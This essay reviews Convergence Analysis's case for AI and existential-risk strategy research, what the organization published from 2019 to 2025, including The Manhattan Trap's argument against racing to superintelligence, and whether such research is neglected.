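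"A case for strategy research" says researchers shouldn't share ideas that pose information hazards, but it leaves each researcher to decide which ideas those are. This is dangerous because of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five people independently find the same hazardous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they shared their judgments and published only when a majority approved, the chance would be under 1%. In practice their errors would be correlated, so the gain would be smaller, but asking a few well-informed people first is still much safer than deciding alone. Rozendal mentioned that a network for sharing drafts privately already existed.

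Another critic was confused by the idea that such research should be done in public. Convergence replied that it was prioritizing research on how to handle information hazards. The critic answered that strategy research was most likely to increase risks through attention hazards, where harm comes from drawing attention to something, and declined to discuss the details in public. This caution may have been right, but it meant that other readers, including donors, could not judge the argument.

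### Is general advice less dangerous?

Rozendal and colleagues consider strategy research safer than tactical advice partly because its recommendations are general, but general advice also reaches more people. Suppose twenty projects each have an independent 20% chance of doing one unit of harm. The expected harm is 4 units, but the chance that more than half of the projects do harm is below 0.1%. If instead all twenty follow one strategic recommendation with a 5% chance of making every project harmful, the expected harm falls to 1 unit, but the chance that all twenty do harm is 5%. Rozendal and colleagues could therefore be right about the average harm and still underestimate the worst case, which matters a great deal to people trying to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

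General claims can also lead to action before anyone corrects them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, in which he warned of imminent global famine. Several governments acted on fears of overpopulation that were wildly overblown, and many Indian states required people to be sterilized before they could get water, electricity or medical care. Dafoe described a similar danger to Wiblin and Harris. Vladimir Putin told Russian students at a televised event that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and media everywhere repeated the remark. Dafoe warned that talking about an arms race can make one more likely, because each side has to worry about what the other believes. Neither Ehrlich's book nor Putin's remark was careful strategy research, but a careful report could spread in the same way if journalists and politicians simplified it.

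Advice to wait can also do harm. In 2017 Flynn reported a wide consensus against proposing concrete AI policies too early, apart from a few robust ones such as funding safety research. A commenter replied that if AI strategists held back, governments would still make policy, but with less thought, and whoever had advised them early would keep more influence. Rozendal and colleagues warn of this danger too, saying that strategy research could overstate uncertainty and lead careful people to hold back while less careful ones take the lead. Their own case depends on a general claim about how uncertain the field is, and if they overstate that uncertainty, the people most likely to hold back are careful readers who take the article seriously.

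## What came of the proposal after 2019?

When Daniel asked for examples of valuable strategy research, Kristoffersson replied that he was considering two follow-ups, one describing concrete projects and the other setting out a research agenda. Convergence's main publications of 2020 were closer to the research agenda.

### The publications of 2020

Shovelain and Kristoffersson thought that people reasoned about existential risk too informally, and in *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* (2020) they proposed a way to graph it. In the simplest version, the world is a point on the graph. The horizontal axis shows its distance from a future with "unfriendly" AI, which stands for existential catastrophe, and the vertical axis shows its distance from a future with friendly AI, which stands for lasting safety. As technology advances, the point traces a path, usually moving closer to both outcomes.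 Once either coordinate falls below zero, the world has reached that outcome and can't leave it. Interventions, such as funding a line of safety research, change the path's direction.

Nobody knows exactly where the point is or how it will move, so Shovelain and Kristoffersson replace it with a probability distribution that spreads and drifts over time. The probability of catastrophe then depends on how many of the possible paths end in catastrophe. Two researchers can also use the graph to find out why they disagree. For example, they may agree about how much a project would bend the path but disagree about where the path starts. If unfriendly AI is already close, the world may reach it before the path has bent far enough to avoid it.

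An EA Forum reader used the graph to propose a rule for funding research. Suppose safety is 100 steps away and catastrophe is 10. If each project moves the world 20 steps towards safety and 3 towards catastrophe, catastrophe arrives during the fourth project, with safety still about 33 steps away. The reader suggested refusing to fund projects that gain fewer than ten steps towards safety for each step towards catastrophe. A project would then have to cover at least as large a fraction of the remaining distance to safety as to catastrophe.

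This is a useful correction to the idea that research is good if it helps safety more than it helps danger. But someone replied that Shovelain and Ozzie Gooen had made somewhat similar arguments in an older post, so the graph may have clarified an existing idea. No one can yet apply the rule to a real project, because Shovelain and Kristoffersson left open how to measure distance. They suggested hours of work, bits of information and calendar time, among other options. They called the model a work in progress and warned that it wouldn't do much good unless someone calibrated it or combined it with more applied work.

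Michael Aird wrote *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020) for Convergence. He collected questions whose answers might be crucial considerations and placed them at the strategy level of the 2019 research spine. He mostly left out moral questions because he took longtermism as his starting point.

Aird grouped the questions by topic and broke each large question into smaller ones. Under the timing of work and donations, for example, he asks how people's leverage over the future will change and, within that, how neglected longtermist causes will be. Other topics include AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and the collapse of civilization. He was mainly interested in questions whose answers explain why longtermists choose different strategies. Two donors who disagree about whether to give now or later could use the list to find a question they answer differently. He also meant the collection,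 with its linked notes, to serve as a research agenda and a reading list.

He left his questions to later work, including how often people have discovered new risks and causes, and how that rate is changing. Answering that one would have helped settle the argument between Daniel and Kristoffersson about how much was left to discover.

### The relaunch of 2024

Convergence remained a research collaboration until 2021 and spent the next two years expanding its team. In 2024 Kristoffersson and Cheng announced that it was becoming an institute with ten researchers and other professionals. Its mission was now about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

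Convergence Analysis planned to research scenarios, study proposed policies in detail, and inform the public about AI. Scenario researchers identify the factors that most affect the future, such as how soon transformative AI arrives, and work out what different combinations of them could lead to. They then look for strategies that reduce existential risk across all the plausible scenarios. Scenario research fits the 2019 definition of strategy research well, whereas a study of one policy is usually tactics research.

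The main source on the results is Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025 while the organization was raising money. It reports that a team of nine produced 20 articles in 2024 on a budget of $950,000. Convergence says its advice to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security directly informed a proposed rule on reporting requirements for AI with both civilian and military uses. It also says the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes specific language from its recommendations. Its staff worked with researchers from other think tanks on a proposal for a registry of AI chips, which reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee but went no further.

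These are large claims for a small group, but Convergence doesn't quote the passages it says it influenced or cite officials who confirm its role. The claims also mostly concern tactics. Convergence attributes its influence on both the American rule and the European code to its work on model registries, official lists of AI models that show regulators what developers are building. For its scenario research, it reports a network of more than 30 researchers. For its work on theories of victory, or accounts of how the world could become safe from AI, it reports praise from peers and discussion on the EA Forum. It doesn't name a decision that either line of research changed.

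Convergence describes one case in which broad research guided narrower work. While surveying AI regulation in the US, China and the EU, its staff noticed that few people had studied model registration, so they wrote its report on registries. Rozendal and colleagues had hoped for this sort of guidance, although the research that the survey informed did little to develop strategy.

### The argument against racing

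Convergence's best candidate for a strategic finding comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, January 2025). The paper examines the argument that the US must build artificial superintelligence before its adversaries do. A commission that advises Congress on China had recently recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win the race to artificial general intelligence.

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the case for racing and work out what follows, without trying to settle when superintelligence might arrive or how likely people are to lose control of it. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival.

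On these assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded, hoping that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike wouldn't provoke nuclear retaliation. The US would also need a very sudden gain in capability to get a military advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it, but control is hardest to keep when capabilities grow that fast. Even if the US kept control, the few people in charge of the system would gain so much power at home that liberal democracy probably couldn't survive, even though protecting it was a reason to race.

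Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that neither races, and it races only if it expects the other to. States in a trust dilemma could avoid the race if they could reliably check that nobody was secretly building superintelligence.

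A commenter on the LessWrong post of *The Manhattan Trap* wasn't sure about this, because a state might still prefer to race while its rival held back, even if citizens of both countries might be better off if neither raced. Whether racing alone is better depends partly on the probability of disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that compared with mutual restraint, a state gains 1 unit if it races alone and wins, and loses 10 if the attempt ends in war or loss of control. Racing alone is then better whenever the probability of disaster is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that the danger grows with the prize, but they don't show that it is always large enough to make restraint the better choice.

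Advanced AI might also make agreements easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions that such systems could help monitor arms control, reduce misperception and allow countries to make binding commitments. But most of these benefits would come after someone had built one, too late to prevent the attacks that Katzke and Futerman fear during the race.

Convergence reported more than 400 downloads of the paper in its first month. In April 2025 Katzke and Futerman published *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, a shorter version for a wider audience. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel (2026) cites the original and argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium.

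Less is publicly known about Convergence after the spring of 2025. In its review, it expected to run out of money that June and asked for $440,000 to continue until the end of the year. Its largest project at the time was the AGI Social Contract, on economic policy for a world with artificial general intelligence. Cheng, formerly Convergence's head of AI governance, now leads that project and directs research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that wants everyone to share in the economic benefits of AI. In December 2025, the newest posts shown in *Convergence Analysis (org)*, LessWrong's index of the organization's work, were from early that year, though the index sorts posts by relevance and may not have shown later ones.

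Kristoffersson, whose forum profile still describes him as chief executive, was still defending this kind of research in 2025. He argued that people should ask when various stages of AI will arrive and what kinds of AI they will involve, because the right safety measures depend on the answers. For example, he thought teaching AI human values was turning out to be much easier than early writers on AI safety had expected.

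### Who else took up the idea?

Sam Clarke's 2022 overview of AI governance covers work ranging from strategy research through tactics research to policy, and credits posts by Convergence among its sources. Clarke added that strategy research can address narrow questions. For instance, estimating how much computing power the human brain uses could help researchers predict when transformative AI will arrive, and so decide what to aim for. Clarke left Convergence off the list of organizations doing strategy research, which a commenter pointed out. *A summary of current work in AI governance* used Clarke's account of strategy research in 2023.

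Luke Muehlhauser reached a similar diagnosis to Convergence's in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), but he doesn't say he got it from them. He led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and had spent hundreds of hours discussing with experienced people in the field which goals were worth pursuing. He found very little agreement. They didn't even agree on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers existential risk, so they were still uncertain about the sign of a key parameter, as Bostrom had been in *Superintelligence*.

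Muehlhauser had less faith in research as the solution. He and several others had spent years trying to clarify the strategic situation, and he couldn't tell whether they had made much difference. He advised most people who wanted to try such research to study widely, talk to experienced researchers, and work in a government or a leading AI company first.

Muehlhauser treated the lack of agreement as a sign that the field lacked strategic clarity. In 2022 Matthijs Maas separated the two. Strategic clarity means having a detailed, well-grounded account of the problem and what to do about it. A field has strategic consensus if almost everyone shares the same account, and strategic coherence if different groups at least don't seriously damage one another's efforts. Maas thought that a field with several clear strategies and no consensus might do well, perhaps even better, if it had coherence.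 If he is right, disagreement among experts is weaker evidence that more strategy research is needed than it seems, because each of them may already have a reasonable plan.

A report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, shows how research can help people who disagree. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues describe nine visions of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI. They ask how each would deal with AI takeover, war and the concentration of power, and which policies would help achieve it. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them, while increasing America's lead over China looks less valuable under those meant to preserve a balance of power. The ratings of the visions are subjective, but even a donor who can't choose between them can support cybersecurity fairly safely.

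Scenario research has also spread to organizations with closer ties to government. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarizes a workshop on AI and national security held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office. CFG's *The future of AI* offers policymakers five scenarios for testing their plans, ranging from stalled progress (a new "AI winter") to an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with senior national security leaders to study how AI might affect deterrence and national power. Daniel had recommended similar interviews in 2019. None of this work can be credited to Convergence on the available evidence, since scenario planning was already common among policymakers.

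### Did Convergence pass the test?

Daniel had given Convergence a few years to deliver valuable strategy research. By the end of 2022 it had published the graph of possible futures, Aird's collection of questions, and other posts on method. These could help people think more clearly, but they mostly organized existing ideas. Neither of the two main publications contained a finding about the world that would lead a donor to move money from one risk to another.

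*The Manhattan Trap* comes closer, because a government that accepted its argument would have a reason to change its policy. It appeared more than five years after the two men agreed on the test, which is late, though Kristoffersson had warned that such work might need time. Katzke and Futerman cite several earlier calls for international cooperation on superintelligence. They added an argument for cooperation that starts from the racers' own assumptions. That advances the debate, but it isn't a discovery on the scale of realizing that AI might be an existential risk.

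Convergence didn't prove Daniel wrong. Its publications give little reason to think that researchers can reliably find new crucial considerations by this method. If its claims about policy are accurate, it produced valuable work, but mainly of the more concrete kind Daniel already favoured.

The research that Muehlhauser found most informative also supports Daniel's view. His list included studies by OpenAI and Open Philanthropy on when advanced AI might arrive, work by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on the supply chain for computer chips, and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Most of this research depended heavily on data or knowledge of a particular industry. But "A case for strategy research" defines strategy research broadly enough that much of it could count. Rozendal and colleagues may therefore have been right that research could still reduce strategic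 uncertainty, even if Convergence's more abstract work did little to help.

### Is strategy research neglected?

In their conclusion, Rozendal and colleagues called strategy research neglected but gave no figures for the people or money involved. The nearest early figure is Clarke's guess that about 60 people motivated by the very long-term effects of AI were working on its governance in 2022. Only some of them would have been strategists, and the figure doesn't cover other existential risks. No published figure for 2025 or 2026 seems to separate strategy from other work on AI governance.

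Such a count would be hard to make. According to *A summary of current work in AI governance*, much strategy research remains unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much exists. The total would also depend on how strategy research is defined. The field might look quite well staffed if the count included everyone who forecasts AI progress or studies chip supply chains, but a count of only those who compare whole strategies would be much smaller.

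Muehlhauser's experience suggests that money wasn't the main shortage in 2021. Open Philanthropy struggled to find enough good grants in AI governance, partly because few people had both the skills and a longtermist outlook. Extra donations would have done little unless they also brought in suitable researchers. Convergence's appeal for money in 2025 is only weak evidence of a wider funding shortage, because it shows that one organization needed funds. Donors may have thought strategy research was worth supporting but preferred someone else to do it.

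Some people still see a gap. MATS, a research training programme, lists a new AI strategy organization that Benjamin Chang and Eli Rose planned to launch in the fall of 2026. They want to find out which capabilities, if any, AI developers could plausibly achieve within twenty years that could destroy the United States as thoroughly as a large nuclear war. They plan to use intelligence analysts' methods to describe each route to disaster as concretely as possible, and then look for policies that would help the country survive. Founders naturally believe their organization is needed, as Convergence's did, but Rose used to be a program director for AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so Rose was well placed to see what others were already doing.
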